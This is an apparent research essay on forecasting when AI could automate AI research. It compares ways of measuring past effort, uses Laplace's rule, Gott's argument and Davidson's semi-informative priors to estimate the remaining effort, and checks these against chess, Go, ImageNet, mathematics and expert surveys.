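This question made no difference for most of the field's history, but it matters now because the amount of work AI systems do is growing much faster than the number of human researchers. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, was recently doubling about every month. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the supply of human researchers grows by at most 4% a year, while AI research effort grows at least 25-fold a year. The 25-fold estimate is the product of tenfold yearly growth in effective compute and 2.5-fold yearly growth in the computation available for running models.

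In the supplement to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10^13 tokens (short pieces of text) a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, or one working day. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or 2 million to 200 million allowing for a tenfold error either way. At 250 working days a year, 20 million researchers would take about three weeks to match niplav's mean estimate for the whole history of AI research.

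The conversion assumes AI that works at expert level, so applying it to current systems would mean assuming that AI has already crossed the threshold. It would also count every token as research, including those OpenAI sells to customers.

Ignoring AI's work is no better, because people no longer have to solve the problems that AI has solved. The most consistent method is to count AI's work as the human time it replaces. If an agent saves a researcher a day of debugging, it adds one researcher-day. If she has it run 50 variations of an experiment that she would never have tried herself, it adds the time she would have spent getting the same useful result another way. That time is hard to estimate, and for many of the variations it will be close to zero.

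Counting AI's own work hardly changes the past total. If AI had done the equivalent of a quarter of human researchers' work throughout 2025, the middle estimate from niplav's model would rise by about 5%. Counting it matters far more for the remaining effort, because the speed-up from AI assistance determines how fast new researcher-years accumulate.

### How long the total takes to double

If yearly effort has long grown by a factor g each year, the total to date equals the current yearly rate divided by ln g (the natural logarithm of g), and the time it takes to double is

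ln 2 / ln g.

The size of the total doesn't appear in this formula. If niplav's model misses half of all researchers in every year, the total is wrong by a factor of two, but its doubling time is unaffected. A forecaster can therefore predict when effort will double without an accurate count, as long as the growth rate is right.

The doubling times below are arithmetic from the published growth rates, and assume that each rate continues.

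| Unit | Growth per year | Source of the rate | Time for the total to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years since 1956 | Constant | Count from 1956 to 2026 | 70 years |
| Researcher-years, at the rate for all US research | 4.3% | Davidson | 16.5 years |
| Researcher-years, from AI papers up to 2019 | 11% | Davidson | 6.6 years |
| Researcher-years, at the top of niplav's range since 2012 | 40% | niplav | 2.1 years |
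| Staff-years at OpenAI, lower estimate | 100% | *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* | 1 year |
| Staff-years at AI companies since late 2022 | 2.4-fold | *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 9 to 10 months |
| World AI computing capacity | 2.6-fold | Epoch AI | 9 months |
| Spending on computing at OpenAI and Anthropic | 3-fold to 4-fold | Epoch AI | 6 to 8 months |
| Computation in the largest training run | 5-fold | Epoch AI | 5 months |

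As measures of growth in the number of people, the 11% rate is out of date and the company rates are too narrow. Douglas and Verstyuk find that patents and publications double about every ten years, which implies even slower growth of around 7% a year. The middle of niplav's range since 2012 is 27%, which would double the field's total in about three years. Three years is a reasonable working figure, but the evidence is consistent with a doubling time of anywhere from two to ten years.

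If research effort grows by a steady 11% a year, half of all past effort falls in the last seven years, and with faster growth that half falls in an even shorter period. When effort grows by a factor of g each year, the latest year's share of the total is 1 − 1/g. That share is a tenth at 11% growth, 29% at 40% growth, and half when yearly effort doubles every year. For training computation growing fivefold a year, the share is 80%. In the middle-value version of niplav's model, the five years from 2021 to 2025 contain over 60% of all researcher-years since the 1956 Dartmouth workshop.

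The past total is therefore easier to repeat than it sounds. Without hiring anyone, the field at its modelled 2025 size could repeat all its past work in about five years, and a company whose staff has long grown 2.4-fold a year could repeat its own in about 14 months.

Growth this fast may not last. A company with 5,000 employees growing 2.4-fold a year would have about 2.3 million after seven years, though *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* doesn't predict that hiring will run into hard limits before 2033. If hiring slows to the pace of ordinary research, each further doubling will take many years, as it did for most of the twentieth century.

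The choice of unit also affects how much a forecaster can learn from the field's failure so far. Davidson's central probability of artificial general intelligence by 2036 is 4% when he measures past effort in calendar years, 8% in researcher-years and 15% in computation. AI researchers have been trying and failing to reach this goal since 1956, but most of the researcher-years have been spent since 2020.

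## What past failure alone says about the effort still needed

Suppose a forecaster knows only that AI research has used up E units of effort without reaching the threshold. Two well-known arguments then give a median of about E for the remaining effort, and they are the best support for the equal-effort claim. Both depend on what the forecaster believed about the problem's difficulty before the research began. Other reasonable starting beliefs give a k of about 5, or of hundreds of millions.

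### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumed that every chance between 0 and 1 was equally likely. As Davidson explains, this gives the same result as starting the count with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. The chance of success on the next trial is then the share of successes among all trials, real and imaginary.

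For AI, every real trial so far is a failure. After n failures there is one imaginary success among n + 2 trials, so the next unit of effort succeeds with probability 1/(n + 2) and fails with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). The chance that the next m units all fail is

(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + m)/(n + m + 1) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1),

because each denominator cancels the numerator after it. The chance of success within m more units is therefore

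m/(n + m + 1).

When m equals n, the chance of success is n/(2n + 1), or just under one half. The median remaining effort is therefore about the same as the past effort, so k is about 1. Davidson applies the formula to artificial general intelligence (AGI), treating the 64 years from 1956 to 2020 as failed trials. The chance of success in the 16 years to 2036 is then 16/81, or about 20%.

For large n, the chance that the remaining effort is more than k times the past effort is 1/(1 + k). There is a one in four chance that it is more than three times as large, and a one in a hundred chance that it is more than 99 times as large. Very large values are likely enough that the average remaining effort is infinite. Laplace's rule therefore supports the equal-effort claim only as a median with wide uncertainty, not as an average.

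### A random moment

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached the same odds by a different route. Imagine an observer who turns up at a random point in the course of a project, with every point equally likely. If f is the fraction of the total effort already done, then f is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1, and

k = (1 − f)/f.

Half the time, f is above one half and k is below 1, so the median of k is again 1. k exceeds 3 only when f is below a quarter, which happens one time in four. In general, k exceeds any positive number x with probability 1/(1 + x), as it does under Laplace's rule.

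Gott's argument doesn't require trials, but it assumes that we are asking at a random moment in the field's history. People who ask in 2026 how long it will be until AI can do AI research often ask because AI has recently become good at programming, so 2026 is a poor candidate for such a moment.

The estimate also depends on whether we pick a random year or a random researcher-year. For a random year between 1956 and success, the median k is 1 in calendar years, which means about 70 more years. For a random researcher-year, the median k is 1 in researcher-years, which means the total so far must double. That would take about three years if the field keeps growing at roughly its recent rate, because exponential growth puts most researcher-years near the end. Gott's argument gives no reason to prefer one choice over the other.

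Laplace's rule has the same problem. Davidson found that the probability it gives for AGI by 2036 rises from 20% to 71% if each researcher-year, rather than each calendar year, counts as a trial.

### Uncertainty about the scale of the problem

Laplace's starting belief is about the chance of success per trial. A forecaster could instead start by assuming that the total effort needed is unknown, even to within a factor of ten or a thousand. A log-uniform prior represents this by giving each tenfold range of effort the same probability. Success is then as likely to take between 1 million and 10 million researcher-years as between 10 million and 100 million.

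This prior needs a cap, M, which is the largest total effort the forecaster thinks possible. Once the field has spent n units without success, the probability is spread evenly between n and M on a logarithmic scale. The median total is the midpoint on that scale, √(nM), which gives

k = √(M/n) − 1.

Suppose the field has done 1 million researcher-years of work. With a cap of 4 million, the median total is 2 million and k is 1. With a cap of 100 million, the median total is 10 million and k is 9. With a cap of 10 billion, k is 99. The equal-effort claim is correct only for a forecaster who knows enough about the problem to be sure that the total will be at most four times the effort so far.

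Removing the cap doesn't help. There are infinitely many tenfold ranges above n, and if they all have the same probability, the probabilities can't add up to 1. The belief then has no median, so k is undefined.

Realistic caps can be enormous. Davidson tries a log-uniform prior for the computation needed to train AGI. It runs from 10^21 operations, roughly enough to run a human brain for two weeks, to 10^41, Cotra's estimate of the computation in animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint between Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 operations and that cap is about 7 × 10^33, or 14 million times Grok 4's total. Davidson also assigns a 20% chance to AGI needing more computation than evolution did, which raises the median further.

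### Four inputs instead of none

Davidson calls the reasoning behind the equal-effort claim "suspect". By the same reasoning, someone who sees a month-old building and knows nothing else about it might guess that it will stand for another month. The guess is silly because the observer knew before learning this building's age that most buildings last much longer than a month.

Laplace's rule leaves out the common knowledge that ambitious research projects rarely succeed right away. Applied in 1956, it would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. The results also depend on the length of each trial. With monthly rather than yearly trials, the chance of success within the first ten years is 99%.

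Davidson keeps the assumption in Laplace's rule that each trial has the same unknown chance of success, but lets the forecaster choose four inputs that the rule fixes.

The most important input is the first-trial probability, which Davidson writes as 1/N. It represents how hard the problem looked before anyone tried it. Laplace's rule sets it at 1/2. Based on comparisons with other ambitious projects, Davidson prefers a value between 1/1,000 and 1/100 per calendar year, with a central estimate of 1/300. On his usual settings, 1/300 gives a 25% chance of success in the first century and a 50% chance within 299 years. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives his best guess for the resulting probability of AGI by 2036 as 4%.

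The number of virtual successes, v, controls how quickly failure lowers the forecaster's estimate. After n failures, the chance of success on the next trial is

1/(N + n/v).

If the estimate starts at 1/100, a hundred failures reduce it to 1/110 when v is 10, to 1/200 when v is 1, and to 1/1,100 when v is 0.1. A forecaster who is more confident in the starting estimate would use a higher v. For example, a coin known to be fair and a coin of unknown bias both start with a one in two chance of heads, but ten tails in a row should change the forecast only for the unknown coin. Davidson considers values of v between 0.5 and 1 the most reasonable and mostly uses 1.

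The start date determines how many failures count, but it makes little difference when the first-trial probability is low. Davidson gives the example of a traveller who has spent ten dry days in an unfamiliar country. If she first put the daily chance of rain at 1/2, her estimate falls to 1/12. If she first put it at 1/50, her estimate falls only to 1/60, because she expected ten dry days anyway. Likewise, moving the start of AI research from 1956 to 2000 raises the probability of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 4.8% when the first-trial probability is 1/300, and from 12% to 19% when it is 1/50.

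The last input is the definition of a trial. A trial can be a calendar year, but Davidson also defines trials by researcher-years and by computation. For researcher-years, his preferred trial is a 1% increase in the total so far, which is 10 researcher-years when the field has done 1,000 and 10,000 when it has done a million. Doubling the total always takes about 70 trials.

Davidson rejects the simpler method of counting each researcher-year as one trial, for two reasons. If the number of researchers grows exponentially, the probability of success concentrates around a particular date, which is too precise for someone who knows so little. The forecast also never becomes more pessimistic, so even after a thousand years of growing but fruitless effort, success in the following year would look as likely as ever. Counting each 1% increase in total research effort as a trial suits a forecaster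 who doesn't know the required effort to within several orders of magnitude. Davidson also derives this method from a standard economic model of research, assuming that each 1% improvement in AI technology has the same chance of producing AGI.

### What these rules imply for k

Davidson doesn't calculate an effort ratio, so the values of k below are arithmetic from his inputs. With one virtual success, the chance of success within m more trials is m/(N − 1 + n + m). The median wait is therefore N − 1 + n trials, and

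k = 1 + (N − 1)/n.

When he published the report in 2021, there had been about 65 failed years. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the median wait was another 364 years (299 + 65), and k was about 5.6. By 2026 there have been 70 failed years, so the median wait is 369 years and k is 5.3.

The equal-effort claim rests on an unstated assumption about the value of N. With one virtual success, the formula gives a k close to 1 only if N is small compared with the number of failures, which means the search has already lasted far longer than expected. Davidson accepts the reasoning in that case. It doesn't apply to someone who in 1956 expected the search to take centuries, because 70 years of failure would hardly surprise them.

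The claim is more plausible if it only has to be right to within an order of magnitude. In calendar years, k stays below about 3 for any first-trial probability above roughly 1/150, a value inside Davidson's preferred range. He chose that range for AGI, and a forecaster could reasonably pick a higher probability for the narrower goal of automating AI research.

Counting researcher-years gives a very different result. Davidson sets the first-trial probability for this unit by assuming that his calendar-year rule is right for a field whose total researcher-years grow by 4.3% a year, the average for American research. He assumes that AI research grew by 11% a year, so each year of it counts as about two and a half years in that field.

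The next doubling of the total is worth about 16.5 ordinary years, since that is how long doubling takes at 4.3% growth. The 70 years since 1956 count as about 174. The chance that one more doubling will be enough is therefore

16.5/(299 + 174 + 16.5),

or about 3%. Under Laplace's rule, with each researcher-year as a trial, it is 50%.

Most of the gap comes from treating each percentage increase in effort as a trial. At 11% annual growth, total effort has doubled between ten and eleven times since 1956. If a forecaster applies Laplace's rule to 1% increases, the failure of all those doublings lowers the next one's chance of success to about 9%. The median is then another ten or eleven doublings, compared with one when each researcher-year is a trial, so k is about 1,500. The low first-trial probability reduces the chance from 9% to 3%, the same effect as 18 more failed doublings before the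 Dartmouth workshop.

| Rule, as of 2026 | Unit | Chance that doubling past effort is enough | Median k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace, equal trials | Whichever unit the forecaster chooses | 50% | 1 |
| First-trial probability 1/100 | Calendar years | 29% | 2.4 |
| First-trial probability 1/300 | Calendar years | 16% | 5.3 |
| First-trial probability 1/1,000 | Calendar years | 6% | 15 |
| Laplace, 1% trials | Researcher-years | 9% | About 1,500 |
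| Davidson's central rule, 1% trials | Researcher-years | 3% | Over 400 million |

The last figure means that, under this rule, the odds of success are less than even for any amount of research that people could realistically do. If the field has done about a million researcher-years so far, a k of 400 million would keep eight billion people busy for 50,000 years, so it isn't a usable estimate of the work remaining. Davidson reports a similarly long tail. In one of his examples, the number of researchers grows by 12.9% a year until about 2100 and then levels off, and there is still a 28% chance that AGI takes more than a million years.

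The odds are also low when effort is measured by the computation used in the largest training run. After a run the size of Grok 4's, Davidson's four methods for setting the probabilities give the next doubling about a 0.6% to 1.6% chance of being enough. At recent growth rates, the largest run doubles every few months, so these odds are less pessimistic than they look.

Changing the number of virtual successes, v, also has a large effect on k. With calendar years as trials and a first-trial probability of 1/300, reducing v from 1 to 0.5 lowers the probability of AGI by 2036 only from 4.2% to 3.6%, but raises the median k in 2026 from 5.3 to 9.4. Even for a search that has gone on far longer than expected, a v of 0.5 gives a median k of 3. Davidson's estimate that such a search should last about twice as long again is the reciprocal of the yearly chance of success, not the median.

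He argues that any other reasonable family of probability distributions would change his 2036 result by less than a factor of two. That may well be right for a forecast over 16 years, but the same limit may not hold for k, because the median lies much further out, where the shape of the distribution matters most.

### The 2036 forecasts

Davidson combined his central probabilities for the three units (4%, 8% and 15%) by giving each unit a starting weight of 30% and leaving 10% for the possibility that AGI can't be built at all. The combined probability was 8%, ranging from 1% with more sceptical inputs to 18% with more optimistic ones. For 2100, it was 20%, with a range from 5% to 35%.

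A rule that gave AGI a high chance of arriving by 2020 loses weight when AGI doesn't arrive. Suppose a forecaster starts with equal weight on first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000. By 2020, the weight on 1/10 has fallen from a third to about 7%, and the weight on 1/1,000 has risen to 56%.

Updating on past failure can produce odd results when the goal might be impossible. A forecaster who thought in 1956 that AGI would be easier can now be slightly more pessimistic about the near future than one who thought it would be harder. If a forecaster starts with a 20% chance that AGI is impossible and a first-trial probability of 1/10, the chance of impossibility rises to 67% by 2020, and the probability of AGI by 2036 is 5.9%. If the first-trial probability is 1/100 instead, the chance of impossibility rises only to 29%, and the probability of AGI by 2036 is 6.3%.

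Several of Davidson's forecasts of inputs are out of date, including his 11% growth rate for researchers. His conservative case assumed that the largest training run would cost $100 million by 2036 and that computation would be a hundred times cheaper than in 2020, which implies a run of about 6.5 × 10^26 operations. Grok 4 came close to that in 2025. His central case, a $1 billion run, implies ten times as much computation, which the largest run will reach in 2027 if it keeps growing fivefold a year.

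Faster growth means more trials before 2036, which raises the probability of success by then, but the time that has passed without AGI lowers it. With his original inputs, Davidson found that ruling out AGI until the end of 2025 would reduce the 2036 probability from 8% to 4.6%. Neither change has much effect on k in researcher-years. Faster growth brings the next doubling sooner, but the chance that this doubling will be enough stays at about 3%.

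His conclusion about past failure holds up best. He argues that the lack of success since 1956 is a good reason to doubt very high probabilities of AGI in the near term, but a poor reason to assign very low ones. A forecaster who puts AGI by 2036 at 1% would have to have believed in 1956 that the problem would probably take many centuries. With a first-trial probability of 1/1,000, the failures since then barely change the estimate.

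### Objections and replies

A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* accepts that a series of trials is a reasonable model at this level of abstraction, but argues that the framework is "useless" because there is no clear-cut "first trial" whose probability could tell us about later ones. Nobody in 1956 made a single attempt at AGI that could have worked or failed, but the first-trial probability is only a convenient way to write down a belief about a longer period. A forecaster can start by giving the first century of research a 25% chance of success, then work back to a probability of 1/300 for the first year. If she switches from years to months, the probability per trial falls, the number of trials rises, and the forecast stays the same.

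This reply deals with the definition, but the forecaster still needs evidence for choosing 25% for the first century rather than 5% or 60%. Davidson describes all his arguments for particular values as fairly weak, and he thinks other people could reasonably differ from his estimates by a factor of three or more. When effort is measured in calendar years, k is 5.3 if N is 300, 2.4 if N is 100, and 14 if N is 900.

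Each research result also builds on earlier ones, so research isn't a series of independent attempts. AGI was surely less likely to arrive in 1957 than in 1970, but the basic model makes the first year the most likely. Davidson responds with a version in which AGI requires several separate achievements, each with its own unknown difficulty. He keeps the chance of success in the first century at about 25%, so only the timing changes. AGI then becomes much less likely in the early years and somewhat more likely in the later ones. The probability of AGI by 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred. Requiring the achievements to come in order gives similar results.

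The results change so little because the forecaster doesn't know how many achievements are left, and it could be just one. If she knows that several remain, the forecast is much more pessimistic. Davidson applies Laplace's rule to each remaining achievement and finds that the probability of AGI by 2036 is 20% if one remains, 4% if two remain and 0.8% if three remain. The same calculation raises the median k from 1 with one remaining to 2.4 with two and 3.9 with three.

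This matters for AI research if programming and research judgement are separate problems and AI has fully solved neither. But the calculation assumes that the parts are unrelated. As Davidson points out, if a project had a thousand parts and researchers had easily solved 997 of them, this model would still treat the last three as hard. Progress in programming is probably some evidence of how hard judgement will be, so the true effect should be smaller.

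A more serious complaint is that the framework ignores visible progress. Someone who has seen AI systems complete months of programming work knows far more than Davidson's isolated observer, who hears nothing about what existing systems can do. Davidson agrees, and presents his probabilities as a starting point to be adjusted. He says the framework isn't useful when researchers can measure how far they have come and how fast they are moving, as they can with the number of transistors on a chip. In 2021 he thought the state of AI should lower the odds for the next few years, because AI was nowhere near able to run a company or conduct scientific research. For many research tasks, the evidence now raises the odds.

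On the researcher-year rule, the next doubling starts with about a 3% chance of being enough. To raise that to 50%, as the equal-effort claim requires, a forecaster needs evidence nearly 30 times as likely if the threshold lies within the next doubling as if it lies beyond it. AI's share of the code at leading companies might be almost that strong as evidence about the automated coder, since it would be strange for AI to write most of the code and then need a thousand times more research to write the rest. It is much weaker evidence about the superhuman AI researcher. In either case, a 50% forecast would rest mainly on current evidence, and the record of past failure would contribute little.

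The last objection is that the method's forecast barely changes with the difficulty of the goal. Davidson asks whether his method would have given similar forecasts for a chess grandmaster program and for superintelligent AI. He replies that a forecaster should choose different inputs for each, mainly the first-trial probability and the chance that the goal is impossible. For example, a chess program needn't transform society, so the rarity of transformative inventions is no reason to think one unlikely. But he accepts that these judgements are too vague to reflect small changes in the goal.

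Laplace's rule gives every unmet goal with the same start date the same chance of success in each future period, however hard the goal is. If an automated coder and a superhuman AI researcher have the same start date, the rule therefore gives them the same probability of arriving by any given date. But a superhuman AI researcher has to be able to do all the coding, so it can't arrive before the automated coder. The two would then be certain to arrive together, which hardly any forecaster believes.

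Choosing a different N for each threshold avoids this result. With a first-trial probability of 1/100 for the automated coder and 1/300 for the superhuman AI researcher, k in calendar years is 2.4 for the coder and 5.3 for the researcher. But those two probabilities can't come from the record since 1956, because it is the same 70 years of failure for both.

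## How such rules have fared on earlier goals

A forecaster needs evidence from other goals to choose those probabilities, and the same evidence can test the equal-effort rule. If the median k is 1, researchers should reach about half of the goals they are pursuing at any date before their total effort on each doubles. Testing this takes more than one goal, but twenty unrelated goals could be enough. If the rule is well calibrated, researchers would reach ten of the twenty in time on average, and five or fewer only about 2% of the time.

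The choice of goals can determine how well the rule scores. If a test includes only completed projects and applies the rule in a random year of each, the rule will be right about 50% of the time however long the projects took, because each project has as many years before its midpoint as after it. If the test includes only goals that are still open, every forecast whose deadline has passed will be wrong. Well-known goals are mostly of these two kinds, because people forget the projects that researchers dropped. A fair test would use a list of goals written before anyone knew which would succeed, with a record of the effort spent on each.

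### Technologies and conjectures

Davidson gathered four sets of comparable cases, which he calls reference classes, to help choose a first-trial probability for AGI. He picked them because he could get numbers from them, not because they were the most relevant, and none of them meets the standard of a fair test.

Davidson gives most weight to ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build. His 11 examples took a median of 75 years to complete, but all of them succeeded, so they can't show how often such projects fail. He tries to allow for this with a conservative estimate of 1/300 for the first-trial probability, which is also his central estimate. His optimistic estimate gives a field a 50% chance of success within 50 years, and his lower bound is 3% within a century. His first-trial probabilities from the same 11 examples therefore range from 1/3,000 to 1/50.

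Reviewers of his report suggested a much less encouraging class, made up of ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation, turning lead into gold cheaply and flying to the Moon. Of these, only flying to the Moon has been achieved.

For technologies that transformed work and society, Davidson assumes two past cases and spreads them over history in proportion to technological progress. This gives an upper limit of 1/130 for the annual probability of AGI. He accepts that the true number of developments with a comparable impact may be zero. Another class, technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020, contains no outcomes, and he uses it as a check on his method. If ten such technologies would each transform society, and he expects an average of less than 0.5 of them to arrive in a decade, then the first-trial probability for each can't be much above 1/100.

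Mathematical conjectures provide the best data, although Davidson considers them the least like AGI. In 2014 AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI timelines, collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when mathematicians posed and resolved them, and it updated the list in 2020. Asya Bergal reports in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* that the share still open falls exponentially, with a half-life of 117 years. Davidson converts this to a chance of about 1 in 170 a year that an open conjecture is resolved.

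If solution times follow an exponential curve, a new conjecture is as likely to be solved next year as an old one. But the equal-effort rule, applied to calendar years, predicts that older conjectures will take longer. With a half-life of 117 years, mathematicians would resolve about 6% of ten-year-old conjectures before their age doubled, 26% of fifty-year-old ones and 83% of three-hundred-year-old ones. Only conjectures a little over a century old would have the even chance that the rule predicts. In a sample of mixed ages, close to half could still be resolved before their age doubled, because the rule's errors for young and old conjectures would partly cancel out. A 70-year-old problem, as old as AI research, would have about a one in three chance of being solved within the next 70 years.

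Bergal warns that selective memory distorts these figures. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, which would make solutions look too frequent. But especially hard conjectures may also be more famous, which would make solutions look too rare. There are also few data points at the oldest ages, where the curve and the rule differ most.

Counting years also leaves out changes in effort. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes Wouter van Doorn, who works in customer support and took six months off in 2024 to do mathematics, partly because language models were becoming so capable. He is now one of the most active commenters on a website for open problems. If many people like him join in, and AI systems contribute too, conjectures will be resolved faster than the historical curve predicts.

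### AI research as a test case

AI research has gone on long enough to test the rule at several dates. The table uses niplav's (2025) model of researcher numbers, with middle values throughout and the second AI winter moved to the correct years. The threshold is the automated coder. The last column gives the probability that a forecaster using the rule at each date would have assigned to the threshold needing more than all the effort made up to the end of 2025.

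| Forecast made at the end of | Researcher-years so far | Total had doubled by the end of | Total by the end of 2025, as a multiple | Chance the rule gave of needing even more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 5,200 | 1988 | 160 | 0.6% |
| 2000 | 26,000 | 2008 | 32 | 3% |
| 2012 | 79,000 | 2017 | 10 | 10% |
| 2020 | 280,000 | 2024 | 2.9 | 34% |

AI couldn't do all the coding in AI research in 1988, 2008, 2017 or 2024, so the rule was wrong all four times, though by very different amounts. The true k was at least 159 in 1980, while in 2020 it was at least 1.9, which is unsurprising for a forecast with a median of 1.

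These dates depend on the growth rate. If the field had grown by a steady 11% a year, as Davidson assumed, the forecasts' deadlines would have been around 1987, 2007, 2019 and 2027, and the last would still be in the future. Measured in calendar years, the 1980 forecast failed in 2004, but the deadlines for the other three are 2044, 2068 and 2084.

Someone who used the rule in 1980 and reapplied it after every miss would have made seven wrong forecasts by early 2025. No single miss refutes the rule, but seven in a row are harder to explain, because the probability of that would be 1 in 128 if the rule were correct. If each doubling instead had a 10% chance of reaching the goal, seven misses in a row would happen almost half the time.

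This comparison is fair if someone chose AI research as a test case in 1980, but much weaker if they chose it today because the goal is still open, since the rule has only missed so far on every open goal. A goal that takes ten doublings always produces nine misses and then a hit, and the rule can still be well calibrated if such goals are rare enough. If the automated coder arrived at the end of 2026, everyone who applied the rule since late 2023 would have been right, and everyone who applied it earlier would have been wrong.

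If the rule scored only four out of twenty on a list of goals drawn up in advance, that would refute it for goals of that kind, and renewing the forecast wouldn't fix the rule. A score of sixteen would show that a median k of 1 was too high.

### From weak to top human performance

AI now does some research work at the level of a beginner or better, which raises the question of how long the remaining progress usually takes. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, Scott Alexander describes an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that it could take very little time. Measured by brain structure or by the amount of evolution needed, the gap between an average person and Einstein is tiny compared with the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee. An AI system that reaches the level of an average person might therefore pass Einstein almost at once.

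Computer games mostly followed the opposite pattern. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that programs took about 49 years to go from beginner level in 1957 to surpassing the best human in 2006, when the best program was rated 2902 and the best human 2851. Deep Blue had beaten Garry Kasparov in 1997, but one match doesn't establish which player is stronger overall. The early ratings come from a diagram with no stated source, so the starting date is uncertain.

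AI took at least 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman level at Go. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Katja Grace, 2020) dates the first program to 1968, beginner level to 1987 at the latest, and superhuman play to 2017. For draughts, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* gives 4 to 10 years to reach beginner level and another 33 to 38 to match the best player in 1994. AI took about 21 years to go from beginner to high professional level at the video game StarCraft, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020).

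Image recognition programs crossed the range of human performance much faster. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) counts from 1998 at the latest, and estimates that programs took over 14 years to match an untrained person and three more to match a trained one. The best program's error rate fell from 15.3% in 2012 to 4.5% in 2015. The better of two people who had practised on the categories had an error rate of 5.1%. For medical images, the time taken was in between. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* reports that programs for diagnosing this eye disease began just below expert level and took about ten years to reach it.

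These figures give a rough k for the moment when programs reached weak human level. Measured in calendar years, k was about 0.2 for ImageNet, over 1.5 for Go and between 3 and 9 for draughts. Chess programs played like beginners from the start, so almost all the work was still to come. The goals differ even more when k is measured in research effort. In niplav's model, total AI research grew more than 400-fold while chess programs crossed the human range, but only by about 50% while image classifiers did. Most of that research had nothing to do with chess or ImageNet, but the difference is too large for that to explain all of it.

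Grace suggests that people may differ in ability because they carry different harmful mutations. If so, the gap between an average player and a champion reflects how much these mutations can lower performance, and is a poor guide to how hard it is to build a better machine. Alexander considers another explanation, that programs are far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so their overall performance falls within the human range. Research fits this description well, since current AI systems write code quickly but choose experiments poorly.

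Selection affects this evidence too. A commenter on Alexander's post, alexsloat, points out that people hold contests between humans and computers only where both have a chance, so not at tasks like compiling spreadsheets. Tasks that computers mastered almost immediately are therefore missing from the record, which makes the typical crossing look slower than it was. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* mentions a related problem: people test some programs only against experts, so nobody knows when those programs surpassed beginners.

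In mathematics, AI moved quickly from contest problems to research questions. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in July 2025. In February 2026, a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to solve ten research-level questions with AI. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the systems solved over half of them, with varying amounts of human help. It likens the Olympiad results to starting college and First Proof to finishing graduate school.

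That comparison may be generous, because Scientific American reports that a partial proof of one First Proof question was already in an archived copy of its author's website, and that entrants often couldn't tell whether their systems' confident answers were correct. But other evidence does suggest rapid progress. In The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers says that GPT 5.6 Pro has twice solved, on its first attempt, a problem he had spent considerable time on. Years ago, Gowers predicted a golden age in which computers would be useful assistants to mathematicians, but he thought it was unlikely to last long.

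AI research now resembles mathematics more than early computer chess, because general-purpose models do the work and the effort behind them is growing quickly. The crossing from beginner level is therefore unlikely to take the 49 years it took in chess. Mathematics may still be too favourable a comparison, since many questions in AI research can only be settled by expensive experiments. On this record, beginner-level performance doesn't show whether most of the effort is over or still to come.

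### Hanson's collection of estimates

Forecasters can also ask experts directly how far their fields have come. The economist Robin Hanson, who worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, tried this at a 2012 conference on uncertainty in AI. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he guessed that the field had covered 5–10% of the distance to human-level ability in the previous twenty years, with no noticeable acceleration. A few others there with twenty years' experience roughly agreed. He concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away at the current pace, and perhaps a great many centuries.

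Hanson kept asking experts he met until 2017, and ended up with about 15. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) lists their answers:

| Subfield | Expert and year | Share of the distance covered in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% |
| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan, 2012 | 10% |
| Natural language processing | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% |
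| Constraint satisfaction | Boi Faltings, 2013 | Already past human level |
| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Under 1% |
| Language | Henry Kautz, 2016 | 10% |
| Human-understandable explanation | Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | Under 0.5% |

If a field covers 5% of the distance in 20 years, the rest will take another 380 years at the same rate, so k is 19 relative to those 20 years of work. At 10%, 180 years remain and k is 9. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applied this method to all of Hanson's answers and got a median of 372 years from 2020, or the year 2392.

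This assumes that each calendar year brings the same progress. If instead each researcher-year brought the same progress, and the number of researchers grew by 11% a year, the same expert estimates of 5–10% of the distance covered in the twenty years to 2012 would imply human-level AI between about 2033 and 2040, rather than centuries later. However, Hanson's first respondents saw no acceleration even though the field had been growing, which suggests that each researcher-year was achieving less than before.

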